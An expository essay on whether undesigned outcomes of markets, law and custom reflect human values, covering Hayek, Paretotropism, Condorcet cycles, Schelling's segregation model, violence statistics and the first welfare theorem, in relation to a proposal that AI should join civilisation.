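# Whether the undesigned outcomes of markets, institutions and culture reflect human values

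## What it means for a social outcome to reflect human values

Many of the social patterns that people live by emerged without anyone designing them. Farmers, millers and traders each decide what to offer or accept for wheat, and their bargaining produces a going price. Over several centuries, judges in England settling individual disputes arrived at the rule that a person who carelessly injures someone else must usually pay for the harm, though none of them set out to write a general law of accidents. People waiting for a bus form a queue, and nobody knows who began the custom. Each of these patterns came from a decentralised process, in which many people act on their own aims under shared rules and nobody chooses the overall result. A stable social pattern that comes out of such a process is called a spontaneous order.

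Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether the undesigned outcomes of markets, institutions and culture serve the people who live with them. The argument now also bears on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend and in keeping with what people value. Some writers object to the familiar plan of writing those values down as a goal and building a system to pursue it. They argue that markets, legal systems and customs already produce outcomes that embody human values better than any written goal could, so AI should take its place inside them. Judging that proposal requires knowing what it would take for an outcome to embody, reflect or track anybody's values.

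### Order without a designer

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the idea its best-known wording in 1767. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, he wrote that nations stumble on their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson was describing where institutions come from, not claiming that they are good.

Adam Smith's "invisible hand" passage appears in a chapter against restrictions on imports in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith argued that a merchant prefers to keep his capital close to home, where he can watch it, and puts it where the product will fetch the most. Together, merchants make the nation's yearly revenue as large as they can, though each seeks "only his own gain". Smith wrote that a merchant "frequently" serves society better this way than by trying to,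 but people who repeat the passage tend to drop that qualifier. They also tend to forget that Smith was describing growth in revenue, the exchangeable value of what the country produces, which is at most one of the things people care about.

More than a century later, the Austrian economist Carl Menger worked out how money could arise without a plan. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), he asked why people exchange useful goods for small metal disks that they cannot use. Older writers had answered that a law or an agreement turned the metal into money. Menger found no historical record of such an event and proposed a sequence of steps instead.

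Under barter, trade often fails because A wants what B has, B wants what C has and C wants what A has, so no two of them can make a trade. But some goods are easier to sell at a normal price than others. A seller of corn can do so on almost any market day, while a seller of astronomical instruments must wait or take a loss. The instrument seller therefore benefits from accepting corn he does not need, because he can more easily trade it for what he does need. Others see him succeed and copy him. As more people accept a good in this way, it becomes even easier to trade, until everyone accepts it. Precious metals became money among the richer trading nations because people everywhere wanted them, and because they last, divide well and cost little to carry for their value. States later standardised coins, which in Menger's view perfected money but did not create it.

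Menger's account is a reconstruction, and the main historical evidence for it is the lack of any record of a law founding the institution. It does show that an institution useful to nearly everyone could develop through steps that each benefit the person taking them, but it doesn't show whether other institutions developed that way.

The economist Friedrich Hayek did the most to turn these ideas into a general theory. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), he observed that people once credited language, morals, law, writing and money to individual inventors or legislators, and that they still find it hard to believe order can exist unless someone created it. *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), a guide from the IEA, a British free-market institute, describes the common law as his prime example of an institution that evolved. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973) itself, Hayek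 distinguished "made" orders (*taxis* in Greek) from "grown" ones (*kosmos*). A language is a grown order, while a firm or an army drawn up for battle is a made one because someone arranged its parts for a purpose.

Hayek liked to compare social order to a crystal. A chemist can't build a crystal by placing each atom, but can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. The chemist then controls the crystal's general form, but not the position of any single atom. Hayek thought societies face the same trade-off, because an order that grows without design can draw on far more knowledge than any planner has, but no one can control its details.

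In Hayek's account, an order that grows without design is not necessarily good. It has no purpose of its own, though people use it for many purposes. Some habits produce no order at all. If everyone tried to kill whomever they met, behaviour would be perfectly regular but social life would be impossible. Even the wish for a larger income produces a beneficial order only if people also follow certain rules of morals and law, and people may have designed those rules deliberately. Hayek allowed that an order could be spontaneous even if all of its rules were designed, because the designers could not know the circumstances in which others would apply them. So a person can favour undesigned outcomes and still want to choose the rules carefully.

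Later writers disagree about what counts as a spontaneous order. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sternberg (2025) defines it by the absence of a coordinator, which includes language, law, morals, markets and money. In *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, diZerega (2025) includes markets and science but excludes culture, language and the common law. For diZerega, a spontaneous order needs explicit rules that apply equally to everyone and a standard signal, such as a price or a vote, from which people learn whether their plans are working.

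The disagreement has some substance, although it sounds verbal. Only judges make common law, and they long treated slavery as lawful, which coerced people who had no equal part in the process. As diZerega points out, the culture of the slaveholding American South was also a product of human action and not of design. Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, had already separated two things that the tradition treats as one: a pattern that forms out of uncoerced actions, and a set of rules that has outlasted its competitors. Prices coordinate people's plans in markets. Barry saw no obvious equivalent for legal systems, and warned that an undesigned process can reach a dead end that people then have to reason their way out of.

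### Preference, welfare and value

"What people want" is ambiguous. A preference is what a person would choose from a given set of options. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. A value is what a person, on reflection, judges to be worth having, doing or protecting. These usually align.

What people prefer, what is good for them and what they value can differ. Suppose a man comes home from a late shift with one free hour. He would choose to watch television, though sleep would do him the most good. If he thought it over, he would say the hour is best spent writing to a brother he has not spoken to in years, even though he would lose sleep and the letter would probably upset him. Watching television satisfies his preference but does little for his welfare or for what he values.

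Economists represent a ranking like his with a utility function, which gives more preferred outcomes higher numbers. For the man's choices, the function could be *u*(television) = 3, *u*(letter) = 2 and *u*(sleep) = 1. The numbers 50, 7 and 1 would work equally well, because only the order matters. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers matter too. The standard rule is then to multiply each outcome's number by its probability, add up the products and pick the action with the highest total. The mathematics does not determine which ranking the numbers should describe. One could write a second function for the man's welfare and a third for his values. A machine built to maximise the welfare function would send him to bed, while a machine built to maximise either of the others would let him stay up.

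Economists use an idea named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto to compare outcomes for several people without adding up their utilities. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off, by that person's own standard, and nobody worse off. A state is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement is possible. If a baker would rather have £2 than a loaf and a customer would rather have the loaf, the sale is a Pareto improvement, provided it harms no one else.

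Pareto efficiency is a weak condition. If one person owns everything and is unwilling to give any of it up, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because helping anyone else would make the owner worse off. The term "own standard" also has the same ambiguity as the late-shift example. Economists usually infer a person's standard from their choices, which amounts to using preference.

### Three tests, applied to cigarettes

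An outcome that reflects human values has to do more than please people by luck. We can judge it by three criteria. *Match* means that the outcome is what people want. *Responsiveness* means that the outcome would have changed accordingly if people had wanted something else. *Endorsement* means that people would approve of the outcome if they were informed and free to say so.

Office heating shows how an outcome can have some of the properties of match, responsiveness and endorsement without the others. If the thermostat has jammed at 20 degrees and the staff happen to like 20 degrees, the temperature matches their preference but doesn't respond to it, since it would be 20 degrees whatever they liked. A working thermostat adds responsiveness. The staff might still withdraw their approval if they learned that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and then endorsement would fail even though they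 have the temperature they asked for.

Cigarettes are a harder, real-world case. The market does well at matching what people want, at least if what they want is what they choose. Adults who would rather have a packet than the money can buy one in many shops.

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to preliminary federal survey results reported by Richardson (2026), the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Richardson credits the decline to tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and help with quitting, all deliberate measures. The group campaigns for such measures and so has a reason to credit them, but if it is even partly right, the decline is poor evidence that an undesigned process was responding to what people wanted. Education may change what people want, and sellers then follow, but a tax can cut sales to people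 who want cigarettes as much as ever.

A social outcome can result from behavior that people do not themselves endorse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 67.7% of the country's 28.8 million adult smokers wanted to quit in 2022. About half (53.3%) tried during the year, and 8.8% quit. The agency describes tobacco dependence as a chronic condition driven by nicotine addiction, which partly explains the gap. ODPHP, the US government's disease-prevention office, puts the age-adjusted quit rate at 11.4% for 2024, up from 8.5% in 2020 but still far below the share who want to stop.

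Younger smokers express similar regret. In Action on Smoking and Health's *Most Young Smokers Wish They Had Never Started* (2026), 69% of smokers aged 11 to 17 in Great Britain said they would not have started if they could go back. The source is a campaign group, and the figure is probably based on fewer than 200 answers, since only 5.7% of the 2,746 young people surveyed smoked.

Some survey evidence points less firmly in this direction. *Factors and reasons for planning to quit smoking* reports that in Spain in 2021, 45.6% of adult smokers intended to quit, and only 13% intended to do so within six months. People can want to quit without intending to, so the Spanish and American figures are not directly comparable. Still, more than half the Spanish smokers reported no intention to quit, and some of them may well approve of their smoking.

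A smoker can regret the habit and want to quit, yet oppose a ban on selling cigarettes because she values being left to decide for herself. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many smokers do not endorse their own smoking, but much weaker evidence about whether they would reject the market that supplies cigarettes. That market also sells some of the remedies. Of the Americans who tried to quit in 2022, 38.3% used counselling or medication.

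Whether a cigarette sale is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on which of the smoker's preferences is used as the standard. Leaving aside secondhand smoke, the sale is an improvement by the preference the smoker shows in buying the packet, but not by the preference that many of the same smokers hold on reflection.

### Two rival claims

One side holds that undesigned processes embody values. People know more about what they care about than they can put into words, and they act on that knowledge when they buy something, keep a promise, go to court or follow a custom. The outcomes of those acts can reflect that knowledge, whereas a written goal contains only what its drafters thought to include. Barry finds that writers throughout the tradition expected an "ethical payoff" from cultivating such processes. They opposed the utilitarian idea that legislators can sum up the public good from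 individual preferences and promote it directly, because they thought society was too complex for even well-meaning legislators to do this. The claim holds only if people act on their values, which is doubtful for a smoker who wants to quit. The process must also pass those values on without giving a few people's values far more weight than everyone else's.

The other side holds that people must identify their values before pursuing them. How an outcome arose does not settle whether it is good, so people need a standard of what is good before they can judge what a market or a court has produced. *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009) restates a critic's version of this objection. The critic says that arguing that whatever evolves is good commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is good from what merely exists, but that without this inference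 Hayek has no grounds for criticising the orders that people construct. But those who would identify values first must state them correctly, including where people disagree, and whoever pursues those values must do better than the process they override.

Hayek offers less support than one might expect for the view that undesigned processes embody values. He thought it senseless to judge the unintended results of individual action by the standards of conscious conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* reads him as valuing the mutual adjustment of buyers and sellers for its own sake, with "no need for that coordination to be tracking anything beyond itself". Sternberg, a warm defender of spontaneous orders, grants that writers still dispute whether they are always optimal or can sometimes be improved by deliberate construction. On the encyclopedia's reading, anyone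 who would fit AI into markets and customs because their outcomes track human values is claiming more than Hayek did and needs an argument he did not supply.

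## What a societal tendency is, and how it differs from a goal

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) makes an argument of that kind. It updates a book that Allison Duettmann wrote with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson and published through the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. They make their boldest claim in the chapter on AI, *9. Welcome New Players* (Foresight Institute), where they argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence and already aligned with human interests, so new AI systems should join it and not replace it.

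### Why civilisation might drift towards what people prefer

"Superintelligence" here refers to the ability to solve problems. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, borrows a thought experiment from the Agoric Papers, in which Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler analysed computing in economic terms. Someone puts something in a box, passes problems and rewards through a window, and sees which problems it can solve. A box of algae and fish can do little except turn light into chemical energy. A person can solve more problems, and an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more than a person. Few people would dispute that ranking. Whether the civilisation is aligned with the people in it is a separate question, and the argument about it rests on three premises, which Foresight Institute's *2. Overview* summarises.

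People's values differ, and nobody can rank them for everyone. One person wants to grow a garden, another to explore new worlds. To call a change good on balance, someone would have to weigh Alice's gain against Bob's loss on a common scale. The three authors doubt that such a scale exists, especially once some of the parties have artificial minds. In a seminar recorded in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Miller suggested using revealed preferences instead, meaning the rankings that people's choices imply.

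The second premise is that people tend to agree only to what they expect will benefit them. If Alice pursues a plan that benefits her more than it harms Bob, the total benefit may rise, but Bob will resist. Both then expect a fight, which gives each a reason to strike first. Foresight Institute's *4. Skim the Manual* calls this a Hobbesian trap. If a plan leaves neither of them worse off, they have no reason to fight.

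The third premise is that institutions have developed over thousands of years that make more interaction voluntary. Property rights established who owned a cow, contracts let Alice promise her cow tomorrow in return for fruit today, and money removed the need to arrange swaps among several people. Violence also fell, according to the paper, so people could more often refuse a deal without someone forcing it on them.

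From these premises they conclude that society drifts, "as a rule of thumb", towards states that are better for everyone by their own standards. They call such states Pareto-preferred, meaning that each is a Pareto improvement on the present. They call the drift *Paretotropism*, after phototropism, the growth of plants towards light. Miller has given up the related word "paretotopia" because it suggests a state that people could reach, and he means a motion.

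The paper allows for failures. Bob may turn down a deal that benefits him if Alice's share looks unfair. People may also miss an outcome that all of them would prefer because the first to act would lose. For example, Bob won't pay an anonymous seller for a gourd if she can keep the money and run. An escrow account that releases his money on proof of delivery solves that problem, and the paper expresses hope that better contracts and software will solve larger ones.

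The argument also needs a fourth premise, which gets less attention: a deal between Alice and Bob leaves everyone else no worse off. Otherwise the deal is not a Pareto improvement for society. The paper answers that most people have never heard of each other and that most activities have no strong connection to most others. This is true, but one activity can still affect millions of strangers, as the smoke from a power station does. Economists' proofs that trade can reach Pareto efficiency assume that there are no such effects. The premise about consent also has a gap, because people can be wrong about what will benefit them, as many of the young smokers who wish they had never started presumably were.

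### A direction without an aim

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann deny that the drift amounts to a goal. They write that civilisation has "no goals of its own", and add in a footnote to the AI chapter that "while civilization has a tropism, it does not have a utility function". They consider the lack of one an advantage, because people with different ends can compromise under shared rules without agreeing on what the whole arrangement is for. Their favourite precedent is the US Constitution, whose drafters, as they read them, set institutions against each other to prevent tyranny and did not try to maximise anyone's welfare. They fear that someone will use an algorithm to combine everyone's preferences into a single agent's objective, which they regard as a return to central planning.

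A society's state at a given moment includes who lives where, what things cost, and which customs people keep. A state is at rest if nobody in it has a reason to act differently. It is stable if people's own reactions restore it after a small disturbance. A societal tendency is a stable state that a society also moves toward from many starting points. In a supermarket, for example, each shopper joins the shortest queue, so the queues end up about equal however they began, even though nobody is trying to make them equal. If one queue shrinks because its cashier works quickly, new shoppers soon join it and even out the lengths.

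A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, including outcomes that never occur, so it contains more than a direction of change. The shoppers' habit determines how the queues will change, but it doesn't rank opening the shop on Sundays against keeping it closed. Someone with a goal will also look for other means when the usual ones fail, as when a manager who wants short queues opens another till.

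The distinction between a tendency and a goal is less sharp in mathematics. One can write a function that gives a higher number to more equal queues, then predict what shoppers will do as if they were jointly maximising it. This has the form of a utility function, but it only describes where the process leads. One could write a similar function for a river, with higher numbers for lower ground. Inferring people's values from such a function requires already assuming that the process tracks those values.

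### A council with no ranking

For some groups, no such function exists. Suppose a town can afford an arena (A), a bathhouse (B) or a cinema (C), and three councillors decide by majority vote. The first councillor ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B with the votes of the first and third councillors, B beats C with the votes of the first and second, and C beats A with the votes of the second and third.

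To fit the council's choices, a utility function *u* would need *u*(A) > *u*(B), *u*(B) > *u*(C) and *u*(C) > *u*(A). The first two inequalities imply *u*(A) > *u*(C), which contradicts the third. So no utility function fits the council's choices, even though each councillor has one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The council may still behave very regularly. Suppose its rules always put A against B and then put the winner against C, the cinema. A wins the first vote and C wins the second. The same happens the next year, and the council returns to the cinema even after a year in which one councillor's illness changed the result. Yet two of the three councillors prefer B, the bathhouse, to the cinema. They would get it if B entered last, since whichever option enters last wins. The order of voting produces the tendency to choose the cinema, and calling that tendency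 the council's goal would attribute to the council a ranking it doesn't have.

The cycle also shows a limit of Paretotropism. All three options are Pareto efficient, because any move from one to another leaves some councillor worse off. If the councillors needed unanimous consent to act and could not compensate each other, they would stay with whatever the town already had.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

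A process can also settle on an outcome that few of the participants want. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of pieces on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. Each piece stands for a household with up to eight neighbours. A household is content if at least a certain share of its neighbours, such as a third or a half, are of its own kind. If not, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Schelling continued until no household wanted to move, and the mixed board separated into clusters. In Uri Wilensky's 1997 version for the modelling program NetLogo, households that need only 30% of their neighbours to be of their own kind end up with about 70% on average.

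A smaller version is easy to check by hand. Twelve houses, numbered in order, stand in a ring. Each household is either X or O, and is content if at least two of its four neighbours, the two nearest on each side, are of its own kind. Two discontented households of different kinds swap houses if that makes both content. At the start the kinds alternate, so every household has exactly two neighbours of its own kind. Then the households in houses 5 and 6 swap for a reason unrelated to their neighbours.

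| Stage | Houses 1 to 12 | Discontented households | Average share of like neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O X O X O | 0 | 50% |
| Houses 5 and 6 trade places | X O X O O X X O X O X O | 4 | 42% |
| Houses 3 and 8 swap | X O O O O X X X X O X O | 2 | 58% |
| Houses 1 and 10 swap | O O O O O X X X X X X O | 0 | 75% |

The swap between houses 3 and 8 makes both households content, but it takes a like neighbour away from the previously content households in houses 1 and 10. Those two households then swap, which separates the ring completely. After the first disturbance, the discontented households can pair off in four ways, one of which restores the alternating pattern while the other three lead to full separation. The separated ring recovers more reliably. If two households trade places across a boundary, they are the only discontented ones, and the only swap open to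 them restores the separation.

Now suppose that all twelve households like an even mix best but prefer being in a local majority to being in a local minority. At the end, only the four households next to a boundary have an even mix. The other eight have three or four like neighbours out of four. Everyone had an even mix at the start, so going back would be a Pareto improvement. But no two households will make the first swap back, because any swap that gives one a better mix gives the other a worse one. This is a collective trap, a situation that people sustain by each making their own best choice, although most would prefer that everyone chose differently. Apart from the first accident, both households wanted every swap that led there.

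The outcome fails the test of match, since most households want something else. It also does badly on responsiveness, because if all twelve households became tolerant enough to be satisfied with one neighbour like themselves, none would have a reason to move and the ring would stay as it was. The model shows that voluntary steps don't always lead to a result that people want. It doesn't establish that real cities separated in this way, and in the United States discriminatory laws and lending caused much of the separation.

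### Survival, cost, power and chance

Schelling's households at least act on their preferences. Other forces can hold an outcome in place with even less help from anyone's wants.

One is survival. In Foresight Institute's *10. Iterate the Game*, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann expect whatever activity uses resources most efficiently to make up most of all activity. They think that without regulation, this competition leads towards subsistence. They deny that subsistence must involve suffering, and they expect groups stuck in traps to shrink as a share of the whole while the others grow. These claims concern what spreads. If people came to want something else but the same practices kept spreading, the outcome would not change, so it would fail the test of responsiveness.

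Cost is harder to separate from values. A town whose people prefer stone houses will build in brick if brick is much cheaper. Their wants still affect what they build, since they would pay for stone if they cared enough. But when the price of stone falls, they start building in stone even though their tastes haven't changed. The brick houses were therefore evidence of what people preferred at those prices, not of what they valued.

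Power can keep an outcome stable and even make it look popular. At the same seminar as Miller, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most people obey their rulers, and act as if those rulers had a right to govern, because they fear the consequences of disobeying. A survey under such a regime might find wide approval, so approval counts as endorsement only if people are free to say what they think. An audience member asked how unequal bargaining power would change Miller's diagrams of Alice and Bob, but the only reply in the notes is that it would be interesting to see those diagrams.

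Fear of something worse can also keep an institution in place. The paper notes that neither side in American politics finds the Constitution ideal, and that it lasts because everyone fears what a convention to rewrite it might produce. People may well endorse keeping it for that reason, but its survival doesn't show that it matches what they want.

Chance can also produce a stable outcome. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue. As the draws continue, each new ball changes the share of red less, and the share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. Someone who first saw the urn late in the process would find a steady share and might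 look for a reason behind it. But that share is not a tendency by the definition above, because a second run from the same start would settle at a different one. Economists call this path dependence, and their usual example is the Qwerty keyboard. Typists learn Qwerty because most machines have it, so most typists know it and manufacturers keep building it.

Unlike the urn's results, some broad social outcomes may recur even though their details depend on accidents. Weather is similar, in that it is chaotic from day to day, yet December in New York is reliably cold. Path-dependent outcomes can also change, though changing them is often difficult. Once a city has spread out around the car, people in the suburbs can't easily reach the centre without one, and they vote against giving road space to trams.

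Two obstacles can keep people in a poor equilibrium, a state that nobody can improve by acting alone. First, reaching a better state may require passing through worse ones. Card players can switch from hearts to poker all at once, but not by changing one rule at a time, because the games in between are worse than either. Second, large improvements nearly always leave somebody worse off. A simpler tax code would help most taxpayers but hurt the firms that sell tax software, so it is not a Pareto improvement, and a rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would give those firms a veto.

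Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept much of this. They would rather put up with a poor institution until a new one out-competes it than let anyone remove it by force. The old institution may serve a purpose nobody understands, and using force leads to more force. They describe the aim as "depessimizing, not optimizing". That is a reasonable policy for someone who fears catastrophe above all, but it means accepting that society may stay for a long time in states most people would gladly leave.

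### Has violence declined?

The premise about growing voluntariness depends heavily on history. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann rely on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have declined over the long run and that the great powers have kept a "Long Peace" since 1945. They also cite figures from the economist Max Roser, in which violence caused from under 5% to about 60% of deaths in prehistoric and stateless societies, while international violence caused 0.04% of the world's deaths in 2007. The earlier figures count violence of every kind, but the 2007 figure counts only international violence, which leaves out murder.

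Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, dispute the part of the claim about war. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictatorships. The death tolls have a fat tail, meaning that a few huge events account for so much of the total that an average over any ordinary period misses most of the risk. After correcting for this, they estimate that the true mean is at least 1.5 times the recorded mean. They find no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years, the period with more reliable data. Such wars seem to occur at random at a steady average rate, so the time since the last one does not help predict when the next will come.

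A long period without a major war may mean little. If wars on the scale of the Second World War arrive at random about once a century, the chance of none in a given 70 years is *e*^(−0.7), or about 50%. The absence of such a war from 1945 to 2015 would then be unsurprising. Cirillo, in a contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), writes that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

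Part of the dispute is about whether to count deaths in absolute numbers or, as Pinker does, relative to the population of the time. On Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, about 5.4% of the world's population at the time, and the Second World War killed 73 million, about 3.2%. The rebellion is therefore the larger event on Pinker's measure, although its death toll is very uncertain and could be a tenth of the estimate. Cirillo and Taleb object that rescaling inflates old wars and that people should not be content with a merely relative decline. Pinker's measure is still the better one for the premise at issue here, which concerns how likely a given person is to suffer force. But Cirillo and Taleb report no statistically sound decline on that measure either.

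Failing to find a trend does not show that there is none. Huge wars are so rare that a real decline could go unnoticed as easily as a false one could appear. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), in a chapter with Cirillo, nonetheless makes the stronger claim that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". Other statisticians have looked for a date when the pattern of war deaths changed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis in which the most likely date is 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also plausible.

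The evidence on war therefore does not settle the premise. A fall in murder or slavery would support it more directly, because those concern how people treat each other day to day, but Cirillo and Taleb's data do not cover them. Duettmann's 2025 version still claims that violence has declined but now concedes that the decline has not been perfect, "especially more recently". Even a clear decline would be a trend in a single history, which is not enough to establish a tendency. Fear of nuclear retaliation could also explain why great powers avoid fighting each other just as well as a growing habit of voluntary dealing could.

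The rest of the track record is stronger. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. People also live longer, and far more of them can read. Governments planned a good deal of the schooling and sanitation behind these gains, so decentralised processes don't account for all of them. Such gains are attractive whatever a person values, since a longer life leaves more time to pursue any goal. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* cautions that people can agree on health, wealth and autonomy without sharing any deeper values, because these are useful for a wide variety of goals. The fall in poverty is good evidence that people have been getting more of what they prefer, but much weaker evidence about their values, which may conflict as soon as they decide how to use the money.

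## Voluntary exchange and prices

Economists have an older and more exact version of the claim that people get more of what they prefer when they deal with each other freely. It starts with a single sale. Sara owns a book worth 12 to her, meaning she would sell it only for more than 12. Ben would pay up to 20 for it. They agree on 15, so Sara gains 3 and Ben gains 5. Neither had to tell anyone what the book was worth to them, and nobody had to decide who deserved it more.

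### The argument from consent

Extended from one book to a whole economy, the argument has four steps:

1. People trade only when they expect to gain.
2. Each trade therefore benefits the people who make it.
3. People who are free to trade will therefore carry on until no gains remain.
4. The result therefore embodies what people want.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the right to refuse. Sara would turn down an offer of 10 and Ben would turn down a price of 25, so no outside judge has to weigh her gain against his. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann rely on the same right when they predict that society drifts towards states that everyone prefers.

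The argument that voluntary exchange gives people what they want needs an extra assumption at each step, though. People gain what they expect from a trade only if they judge correctly what they are getting. Trade achieves all the possible gains only if the people who could make a deal find each other and agree on terms. Even when no further trade would help anyone, the result reflects what people want only if the trades cover everything they care about. "Want" here means only choosing among the options one can afford, so the conclusion is about preference, not value.

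Trading may not exhaust the possible gains, even when every trade benefits both sides. Suppose Tom has another copy of the book, worth 16 to him, and Priya would pay up to 14 for one. The largest possible total gain is 8, which comes from Sara selling to Ben while Tom and Priya stay out. But Priya may reach Sara first and buy her copy for 13, leaving Ben to buy Tom's for 18. The total gain is then only 6 (Sara 1, Priya 1, Ben 2 and Tom 2). More trading can close the gap. Priya now owns a book worth 14 to her, and Tom, who has just sold his, values a copy at 16. If she sells it to him for 15, the total rises to 8 and the books are with the two people who value them most. This remedy isn't available for services that can't be resold, such as haircuts.

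### The first welfare theorem

A theorem extends the same reasoning to an economy of any size. Powell (2006) notes in *First Welfare Theorem* that the idea of efficient markets is several centuries old but its mathematical justification came much later.

Suppose every good has a price, and write *p* for the whole list of prices. Each person *i* starts with a bundle of goods *e*ᵢ, sells what they like from it, and ends with a bundle *x*ᵢ. The economy is in competitive equilibrium if everyone has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and if the amount of each good that people want equals the amount there is. The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It holds under these assumptions:

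- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody trades on a large enough scale to move them.
- Everything that people care about has a price and a market.
- People know what they are buying.
- Each person cares only about their own bundle. This rules out externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on someone who is not party to it.
- However much people have, there is always a slightly different bundle that they would like a little better.

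The proof is short. Suppose someone could reshuffle the same goods into new bundles *y*ᵢ that left nobody worse off and made Sara better off. Sara's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they could afford. If Ben's cost less, he would have had money to spare and could have bought something slightly different that he liked even better. But then the bundle he chose was not his favourite among those he could afford, which contradicts the definition of equilibrium. Adding up the costs for all *n* people gives

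*p*·(*y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ) > *p*·(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ).

But the new bundles contain exactly the goods that people started with, so at the same prices their total value must be the same. The reshuffle is therefore impossible.

The remark that Sara "would already have bought it" depends on most of the assumptions. She could not have bought it if it had no price, and might not have if she misjudged it. If she wants the man upstairs to give up the trumpet, no bundle in any shop includes that.

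The theorem supports the claim that no gains from trade remain, but it takes people's preferences and the distribution of wealth as given. It also assumes the market is already at equilibrium. Hayek was interested in the separate problem of how buyers and sellers who know only their own business could find the right prices.

### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had been solving the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind knew everybody's preferences and everything available to satisfy them, but no mind does. Much of the relevant knowledge is about particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it often could not put it in a report. A planning office would have to work from statistics, which lump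 together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may be exactly what matters.

Leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only half of the problem, because that person doesn't know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek argued that prices solve the other half. Suppose that somewhere in the world people find a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so people use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know what happened. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the users don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell.

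The scattered knowledge that prices help to gather includes people's ends, so markets that use this knowledge well also partly serve people's values. Hayek's own statement of the problem includes these ends, since he wanted resources to go to "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". If people cared less about tinned food, canners would bid less for tin and more of it would go to other uses. Prices therefore make markets quite responsive, at least to wants that people can pay for.

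But a price doesn't show the purpose behind the demand. Suppose the new use for tin is in munitions, and the buyer is an army preparing to invade its neighbour. The canners see a higher price and use less tin, just as they would if a hospital needed it. They thereby help to equip an invasion that many of them would have refused to help if asked. Hayek admired the fact that nobody needs to know why tin has become scarce, but this also means that people's adjustments serve whatever ends other people are paying for. His argument shows that markets process information, including some about what people want, but not that people would endorse what they jointly bring about.

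Hayek claimed less than that. He wrote that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that people had stumbled on the price system and were still far from making the best use of it. He defended it on the grounds that nobody had designed an alternative that kept certain features even its fiercest critics hold dear, above all the freedom to choose one's own pursuits. That freedom is a human value, but it concerns how people get to live rather than what the market produces.

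### Traders who bid at random

Economists can test how fully trade captures the available gains by giving volunteers private costs and values and letting them trade for profit. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, traces the method to two experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Their prices varied widely, and they captured only a fraction of the available gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith let everyone see all the offers. In his continuous double auction, buyers announced bids and sellers announced asking prices whenever they liked, and a trade happened as soon as a bid met an asking price. Prices quickly approached the level at which supply equals demand.

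Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder found in 1993 that market prices can settle where theory predicts even when traders don't look for the best deal they can get, which had been the usual explanation. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder describes how the discovery came out of a course on program trading. Six buyers and six sellers, most of them business students, traded an unnamed good, and prices soon settled in the low eighties, as theory predicted (82 to 86). The students then wrote programs to trade in their place and asked their teachers for one to compete against.

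Gode and Sunder's program was one line long. A seller asked for a random price between the unit's cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value to that buyer. The program had no memory and did not learn or try to make a profit. Its only restriction was that it never offered a price that would lose it money. Twelve copies of it achieved an allocative efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students. Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible total. Without the resale, the detour through Priya and Tom would score 6 out of 8, or 75%.

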